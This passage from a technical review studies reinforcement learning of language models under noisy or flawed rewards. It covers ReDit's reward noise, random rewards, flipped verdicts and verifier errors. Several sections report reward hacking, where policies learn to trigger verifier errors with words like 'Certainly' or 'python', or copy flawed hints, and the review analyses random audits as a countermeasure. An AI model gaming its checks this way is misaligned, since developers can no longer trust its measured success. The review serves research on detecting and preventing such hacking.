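| Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

Wei and colleagues summarize this as equal performance in about 10% of the steps and a gain of 4% at similar training length. The 4% describes only MATH, where the gain was 4.5 percentage points. It was about 1.6 points on each of the other two tests, and the average over all three is 2.6. The claim about speed matches the results, since ReDit's accuracy after 1,000 steps roughly matched or exceeded plain GRPO's after 9,000. But on MATH, plain GRPO had already reached 47.9% after 1,000 steps and then gained almost nothing,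 so ReDit's advantage there was reaching a higher accuracy rather than reaching the same accuracy sooner.

Some of the gains could be due to chance. Assuming the two runs are independent, sampling error alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 2.9 points on Geometry3K's 601. The MATH gain is well outside that range. ReDit also scored 2.2 to 3.5 points higher on four models from Meta's Llama family and the French company Mistral, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

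Wei and colleagues found that a small amount of noise worked best. They drew noise either uniformly between $-a$ and $a$ or from a Gaussian with the same variance, and scaled it to the size of each reward. With Gaussian noise on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 90.5% for $a=0.05$. It was 89.5% at 0.01 and 89.0% at 0.5, close to the 89.1% of plain GRPO. The shrinkage formula fits the mild loss at $a=0.5$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 and a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers still keeps 87% of its signal.

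At $a=0.05$ such a group keeps 99.8%, so the noise has almost no effect where the verdicts differ. Under GRPO, its effect must come mainly from groups in which the verdicts agree. The shrinkage formula suggests one way this could help on GSM8K, where one of the format rewards subtracts 0.001 for each character after the end of the answer. If four answers are correct and one has a single extra character, GRPO penalizes that answer almost as heavily as if it alone had been wrong. ReDit's noise cuts the influence of the extra character to less than 1% of what it was. A larger denominator in GRPO's normalization would have the same effect.

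Other results are hard to fit into a single explanation. Discarding groups with identical rewards also keeps them from wasting updates, but it left GSM8K accuracy at 88.0%, against 88.2% for the baseline in that comparison. This counts against vanishing gradients being the main problem. ReDit also improved Dr. GRPO by 1.6 points, even though Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so noise this small barely changes its advantages.

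In the experiment closest to RLHF, Wei and colleagues replaced the rule with a learned reward model whose scores ranged continuously from 0 to 1. Noise barely changed the final accuracy, which was 88.2% without noise, 88.1% with Gaussian noise and 88.6% with uniform noise. They conclude that ReDit helps only when rewards are discrete. Learned reward models are more relevant to overoptimization than rules are.

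### The appeal to reward variance

To explain ReDit's speed, Wei and colleagues first prove that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, as described above, though their proof covers the plain objective and not GRPO's standardized and clipped one. They then argue that the noise speeds up learning by raising the reward's variance, citing a theorem from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

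That theorem concerns how much the reward differs from one response to another:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost no slope to climb, however well the model ranks the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes a time of at least the order of

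$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If one reward model has a thousandth of another's variance, its minimum training time is ten times as long. The proof shows that when the variance is small, the gradient and the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

Wei and colleagues add $\sigma^2$ to the variance in this formula and conclude that noise permits faster training. This doesn't follow, because the theorem assumes exact gradients, and independent noise averages out in an exact gradient. The original reward $r(x,y)$ still determines the slope, and its variance is unchanged. For example, a constant reward has zero variance and provides no training signal. Adding noise makes the substituted formula finite, but every response still has the same expected reward, so the slope remains zero. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote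 against confusing their quantity with the variance of gradient estimates, which injected noise increases.

Even a correct substitution would only lower the minimum training time, which doesn't guarantee faster training. Wei and colleagues take an upper bound from another theorem in the same work, which shows only that some inaccurate reward models lead to fast training. They read it as showing that a somewhat inaccurate reward can beat a perfect one. In the proof, the reward model that leads to fast training gives a particular good response a much higher score than all the others, which random noise doesn't tend to do.

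Discrete rewards don't necessarily have low variance. A reward of 1 or 0 with success rate $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, the highest possible for any reward between 0 and 1 with the same average. This variance is low when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and adding noise to the reward doesn't change the success rate.

Noise could raise the variance, as Razin and colleagues define it, if each response got one random number and kept it throughout training. Some wrong answers would then always score higher than they deserved, and the policy could learn to produce them. Noise redrawn each time is safer because it carries no lasting information about any response.

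Greater reward variance doesn't protect against hacking, because it speeds the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. After one pass through the data, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Early in training, some proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. In longer runs with a proxy, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gains but not the largest gold gains, because it was inaccurate.

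### When the reward is nothing but noise

When all responses in a group get the same verdict, ReDit trains the policy on pure noise. Shao, Li and colleagues did this with every group in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Accuracy also rose when the chance of a reward was 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds.

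The result mostly did not hold for other model families. Random rewards had little effect on Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, or made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained much less on AIME 2025, a math competition whose questions postdate the model's training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

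The rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from the model and the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right roughly twice as often as the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama and OLMo models had no comparably useful behavior for training to strengthen.

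#### Clipping

Why would random rewards strengthen a habit? Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. To save computation, GRPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and clipping keeps those updates from going too far. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For each token, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

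where the clip function holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. A positive advantage stops having any effect once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a negative one once $\rho$ drops below 0.8.

Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages have an effect, and they lower the token's probability, while below 0.8 only positive ones do, and they raise it. These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pushed down, which is impossible, but it is pushed up if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. The policy therefore tends to concentrate on tokens it already chooses often.

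Zero-mean noise therefore biases the updates in a real GRPO run, even though it doesn't bias the plain policy gradient. This bias doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good, so if the policy already used an exploit in most of its answers, the bias would make the exploit more common.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, but the test was not clean. They avoided clipping in some runs by changing the batch sizes, which meant those runs made only an eighth as many updates. When they instead deleted clipping from the loss, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping bias as the explanation.

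#### Rival explanations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping does make the policy's outputs less varied, but in their experiments that alone didn't improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, arguing that a strong model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training on noise damages it less. This is a better explanation of why strong models withstand such training than of why they improve because, as Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

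Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for a Llama model. It attributes the difference to MATH-500 problems in Qwen's training data. In the most direct evidence, which Gupta and Joshi cite, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions from partial prompts, against 3.8% for Llama. On this view, random rewards help the model recall solutions. Weaker gains on the newer AIME questions fit that explanation.

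Part of the gain may also be a measurement artefact. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat template, the standard formatting around each question, sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so some of the later improvement may come from the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar doubt about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their reported scores with official and standardized ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues also found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

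Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and one saved only 5 billion tokens into a further stage on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each.

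| Source of the responses | Model in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both models, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference. Mao and colleagues think random updates sometimes bring out an ability the model already has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on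 real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

The best runs overstate the typical gain, though. When the later version trained on the earlier version's responses, one of the sixteen runs gained 66.5 points. That run accounts for over 90% of the average gain, and the other fifteen gained less than half a point each on average. Identifying the lucky run also requires the correct answers, which random rewards don't use. If accuracy rises in one or two runs after noise is added to a reward, the cause may be luck rather than a better reward.

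## Flipping a verifier's verdicts at random

Random flips add variance to rewards, as the additive noise in ReDit does, but they also change the average rewards. They lower the average for right answers and raise it for wrong ones, though the average for right answers usually remains higher.

### The factor J

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose these rates are the same for all wrong answers and for all right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is

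$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Let $J$ be the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, $J$ is 1. If 20% of verdicts flip in each direction, right answers average 0.8, wrong answers average 0.2, and $J$ is 0.6.

In Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean, the flips multiply the average gradient by $J$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the flips change. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy answers a problem correctly, so that the verifier accepts a share $a = \text{FPR} + Jq$ of its answers. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that for large groups the flips multiply GRPO's average gradient by

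$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{a(1-a)}}$$

When 20% of verdicts are flipped, this factor is 0.6 for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 0.41 for one it solves 10% of the time, and 0.15 for one it solves 1% of the time. Random flips therefore slow learning most on problems that the policy rarely solves or rarely gets wrong.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

*Rate or Fate?* works out where this leads over a whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer to some problem, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In a simplified model with large groups, small steps and no KL penalty,

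$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less likely. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With $J = 0.5$, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

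The delay grows late in training if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers (false negatives). With a perfect verifier, the rewards for a nearly solved problem hardly vary, and GRPO amplifies the remaining signal by dividing by their small standard deviation. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so this amplification stops. In the model, the remaining error then falls in proportion to $1/t$ rather than $1/t^2$, so cutting it to a hundredth takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times.

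To test the predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped each response's overall test result independently at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, or two passes through the data. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
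|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the sign of $J$. But the model lost nearly all its ability at $J = -0.1$, a much larger change than such a small negative value would suggest. One possible reason is that responses grew too long and hit the length limit, so they received a reward of zero, which added false negatives. All the noisy runs ended below the noise-free one, but they were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up, and the researchers take no position on where the runs would have settled.

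At $J = 0.3$, false positives harm training more than false negatives. The model's prediction for late training is the reverse, but the policy was still getting most answers wrong. If the policy solves a problem 12.8% of the time, a verifier whose only error is accepting 70% of wrong programs gives 83% of its rewards to wrong programs, while one whose only error is rejecting 70% of right programs rewards only right ones. With groups of eight, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong programs is about 25% larger with the second verifier.

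### Inverting a whole group

The flips need not be independent. If the verifier misjudges one response, it may misjudge every other response to the same prompt, for instance because the answer key is wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four structures of noise on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and GRPO sampled 16 responses per problem. The noise flipped one of the following, with the same probability each time:

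- a single test result for a single response
- all the test results for a single response
- the result of one test for every response in the group
- every result in the group

Inverting the whole group has a simple effect. Each reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$ and the mean becomes $1-\bar r$, so each response's distance from the mean changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage is therefore exactly reversed. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

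$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

In the earlier algebra example, where one of four answers is right, inverting the group's verdicts 20% of the time reduces the average advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.04 and −0.35. An inverted group reverses the policy update, but below 50% noise the correct updates outnumber the reversed ones. The formula applies to the gradient only while clipping is inactive, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

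Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with whole-group inversion, using three to six runs per setting. They used the correct tests to measure average reward on 90 held-out problems, and took the mean of two fixed evaluations late in training. The untrained model scored 48.7%.

| Groups inverted | Score | Difference from noise-free training (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | | |
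| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses were small up to 30%, but the intervals allow for a loss of almost 3 points at 20% and more than 4 at 30%. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs, so the choice of the 90 problems could add uncertainty.

The noise never changed the −0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked code block. Many early responses ran out of space before giving any code, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer. Even with half of all groups inverted, the average run peaked at 59.9%, well above the untrained model, though scores then fell and varied widely between runs.

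Flipping individual responses did more damage. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores during training were:

| What flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Whole group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test across the group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests for a response | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single test results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Most of these noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models. Groups whose responses all deserve the same reward probably explain part of this pattern. If all 16 responses are right, inverting the group gives them all zero, so every advantage is still zero and the policy doesn't change. Flipping each response with 10% probability leaves the rewards in such a group identical only 19% of the time. When exactly one response flips, that correct program gets an advantage of about −3.8. Groups whose responses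 all deserve the same reward become more common as the policy improves, and with individual flips they contribute only noise.

### Flipping 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated a higher noise rate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems using PPO with no KL penalty. Each flip reversed the rewards of all four responses to a question. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness.

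They chose to flip whole questions because they expected independent flips to slow learning without much effect on the final result. The results of Plesner and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for GRPO on a small set of coding problems. PPO may respond differently because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare rewards within a group.

Lv and colleagues suggest that training tolerates wrong verdicts because a response with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning. They tested this by ignoring answers and rewarding phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require correct verdicts, so the high score with 40% flips is weaker evidence that the policy can learn from noisy verdicts than the size of the improvement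 suggests.

The tolerance for noise also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B learned less than Qwen even without noise, and according to Gupta and Joshi its training collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of questions were flipped. $J$ was still 0.4 at that rate, which should only have slowed the training. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. Yet on the coding problems, Plesner and colleagues found that the same Llama model peaked at 64.3% or higher at every noise rate they tried, against 65.8% without noise. They ran each noisy setting only once.

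### Why some experiments show much larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each response's verdict independently and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the noise rate. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 65.7% to 35.0% with an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5. That leaves a $J$ of only 0.1, so a large loss is unsurprising. But the experiments also disagree when $J$ is the same. At $J = 0.7$:

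| Study | Model and task | What flipped | KL penalty | Clipping | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole group | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| *Rate or Fate?* | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Each response | No | Yes | 2.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Each response | Yes | No | 4.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Each response | Yes | No | 5.9 |
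| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Each response | Yes | No | 1.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | Each response | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Each response | Yes | No | 12.8 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the spread. On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter model lost the most and the 3-billion-parameter model the least. The 3-billion-parameter model even lost less at $J = 0.3$ (0.2 points) than at $J = 0.7$ (1.8 points), so some of the variation is probably chance.

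The amount of training matters because flips mainly slow learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, the policy saw each problem twice and noise-free training raised accuracy by only 8 points, so the 2.2 points lost to flips were more than a quarter of the gain. Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 problems about 33 times each, drawing new flips on each pass. The errors on each problem could therefore average out, and the policy had time to reach nearly the same level as without flips.

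With a KL penalty, longer training may not recover the accuracy lost to flips. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and flips weaken only the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, at a fixed penalty, flips lower the accuracy at this balance point. When the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* includes the penalty, it also gives a balance point that depends on $J$.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tried to correct for the noise. They subtracted the FPR from each noisy reward and divided the result by $J$, which makes its average equal to the correct reward. In Dr. GRPO the subtraction cancels, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. For Qwen3-0.6B with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% without noise. The correction recovered over half of the lost accuracy without identifying any wrong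 verdicts, so much of the harm in that run came from the noise weakening the reward relative to the rest of the training objective.

Clipping may account for some of the rest, because it limits the damage from a batch with many wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without it, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Apart from this test, the studies differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

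### Surviving noise and benefiting from it

Noise may have helped in a few experiments. Plesner and colleagues found that the share of problems solved completely peaked at 84.1% with 10% of groups inverted, compared with 81.4% without noise. But each figure averages only the best checkpoints of two runs, and the average reward showed no such gain. Lv and colleagues saw higher peaks with 20% flips on two other tests, but attributed them to fluctuations on difficult problems.

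The corrected rewards of El Mansouri and colleagues test zero-mean noise more closely, because they equal the true reward on average but vary more. With these rewards, Llama-3.2-1B scored 68.5% to 71.0% on GSM8K at the three lowest noise levels, compared with 65.7% without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularization. However, even with the correction, Qwen3-0.6B scored at least 2.5 points below its noise-free result at every noise level. The Llama comparisons also share one noise-free baseline, so an unusually low baseline score could explain all three gains.

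Plesner and colleagues write that their comparisons "do not establish that noise improves generalization or prevents overfitting." The experiments with flipped verdicts also can't show whether noise prevents reward hacking. Each started from unit tests or an answer key, added errors the policy couldn't predict, and measured success with the same kind of check. None included an exploit that the original verifier would accept.

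Random flips multiply every difference in average reward by $J$, whether or not the original verdicts were right. The formula for $J$ therefore predicts that, without a KL penalty, the policy would still move toward such an exploit, but more slowly.

In the earlier example with a KL penalty of strength 0.04, a rare exploit made up about 69% of the best policy's output. Flipping 20% of the verdicts cuts this to about 4%. Raising the penalty strength to 0.067 without any flips gives exactly the same result, as does multiplying every reward by 0.6. All three changes would suppress a correct method just as much if it were equally rare and had the same lead in average reward.

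## Reward errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Many real verifier errors depend on the content of the response, so a policy can learn to trigger them. It can't learn to trigger random flips, which don't depend on what it writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of error in the same training setup. It calls an error random if it is independent of the question and the response once correctness is fixed, and systematic if it still depends on either of them. The rates of random errors stay constant during training, while the rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

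### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could plant errors in a correct verifier and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. They then tested each model on 500 other problems.

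| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
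| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types. In a delay, accuracy lags behind noise-free training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off well below that. In a collapse, it falls, in these experiments almost to zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. The OLMo run that lost half its correct verdicts fits the definition of a delay poorly, since it was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

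Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo padded its responses with repeated words that confused the language detector.

Training plateaued when rewards stopped distinguishing between responses. A verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every response by about step 50. All four responses in a group then earned a reward of 1, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. The plateaued policy could still do the task. Given 16 attempts per problem, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" trigger solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after noise-free training. Qwen trained with the "python" trigger solved only 4.0%.

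The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome of training. When the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final result was worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy toward consistent over- or underestimates.

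### Conditional advantage

The two keywords had different effects because the policy behaved differently with each. It opened with "Certainly" and then worked through the sum as usual, but when it used "python", it wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*_i$ be the advantage that response $i$ would get from a correct verifier. Then

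$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

In the earlier algebra example, where one of four answers is right, the conditional advantage is +1.73 for a phrase found only in the right answer and −0.58 for a phrase found only in the three wrong answers.

To test the idea, the researchers sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They chose 51 phrases and trained a separate policy for each, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the range of results:

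| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers they accompanied, and accuracy levelled off. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, the policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. If such phrases were rare at the start, they tended to disappear harmlessly.

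A phrase can die out even when the verifier always rewards it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes an effect that probably contributes. When two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, plain policy gradient training raises the probability of the more common one faster, so correct answers without the phrase can crowd out a rarer response that contains it. A trigger is also harmless if the policy never produces it. Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect.

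### Would random flips help?

In the earlier example, the exploit always earned 1 and honest work averaged 0.6. Flipping 20% of verdicts narrowed the gap but left the exploit ahead. Rejecting a random fifth of accepted responses, with no rejections flipped, also leaves it ahead, with an average of 0.8 against 0.48 for honest work.

These figures are predictions, since Egashira and colleagues didn't add random flips to a verifier with a trigger. Flips might even make a plateau worse. Once every response contains "Certainly" and earns 1, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. Flips would make the rewards for those responses differ by chance, while right and wrong answers would both average 0.8, so the policy would drift randomly.

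### A trigger that pays only half the time

Egashira and colleagues did test randomness that affected only the exploit. The verifier accepted wrong answers containing the trigger 80% or 50% of the time, and its other verdicts were correct. When the trigger was "python" and the acceptance rate was 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run began to collapse, started recovering after about step 100, and ended below noise-free training. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than without errors.

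Average rewards explain much of this. Responses with made-up code are almost never right, so their average reward is about 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how often the trigger is rewarded. Honest work averages about 0.2 at the start of training but can reach 0.86 for Qwen and 0.94 for OLMo. It can therefore eventually overtake an exploit that averages 0.8, and can overtake one that averages 0.5 sooner. It can never overtake an exploit that always receives a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the reason, because conditional advantage is calculated from the correct verifier's rewards and so doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded.

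"Certainly" is different because a correct response can contain it. If the word triggers the reward error half the time, correct answers containing it get a reward of 1 and wrong ones average 0.5. The policy therefore still gains by answering correctly, as it would under random errors with $J = 0.5$. Training did improve as this trigger became less reliable.

Reducing the reward for the trigger alone can bring its average below that of honest work, which randomly flipping verdicts across all answers can't do. In the example where honest work averages 0.6, a trigger rewarded half the time averages 0.5. But developers can only do this deliberately if they know the trigger or have a better check that can recognize the wrong answers. If they know the trigger, they can stop rewarding it entirely, without any randomness.

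### Random audits

If a better check is impractical to run on every response, developers could run it on a random sample. Suppose a trusted verifier replaces the flawed verdict with probability $a$. A wrong answer that uses the trigger then earns an average reward of $1-a$, while honest work still averages 0.6, so honest work earns more on average once $a$ exceeds 0.4. An exploit like "Certainly" needs less auditing, since any $a$ above zero restores some difference in average reward between right and wrong answers.

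Egashira and colleagues tried something similar, but used the trusted verifier at regular intervals instead of at random. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. With the trigger that caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the trusted verifier on every second step. This fits the exploit's average reward, which is still 0.9 with one trusted step in ten but falls to 0.5 with one in two. Honest solutions could barely match 0.9 even after full training.

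In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier therefore accepted everything, and nearly all further learning came from the trusted steps.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested random audits. Their task was to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, and the flawed verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair but an earlier error, so copying the hint was an exploit. At the start of training, 30.5% of Qwen2-0.5B's responses were right and 39.1% were exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right. In runs where the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted responses, 95.2% of responses were right, and each run used about 72 audits.

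The method uses the exploits that audits catch to estimate which change in the weights would make exploits more likely, then moves the weights the other way. It weights each caught exploit by $1/a$, where $a$ is the probability of auditing a response, so each one counts four times when the audit rate is a quarter. The estimate is therefore the same on average as if every response had been audited, but noisier. The benefit comes from the information the audits provide, and choosing responses at random only reduces the number of audits needed.

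Penalizing caught exploits more heavily may not achieve the same result, because group standardization can cancel the size of the penalty. If an audit subtracts $c$ from the reward of each exploit it catches, exploits average $1-ac$, so with 10% audits, a penalty above 4 would push this average below 0.6. But if an audit catches one of four accepted responses, rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, −3 give the same advantages after standardization. Moya and colleagues avoid this by applying their correction separately from the GRPO update.

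This test was easy because the model was small, the prompt supplied the exploit and the audits were always correct. Random selection may not be enough in other settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

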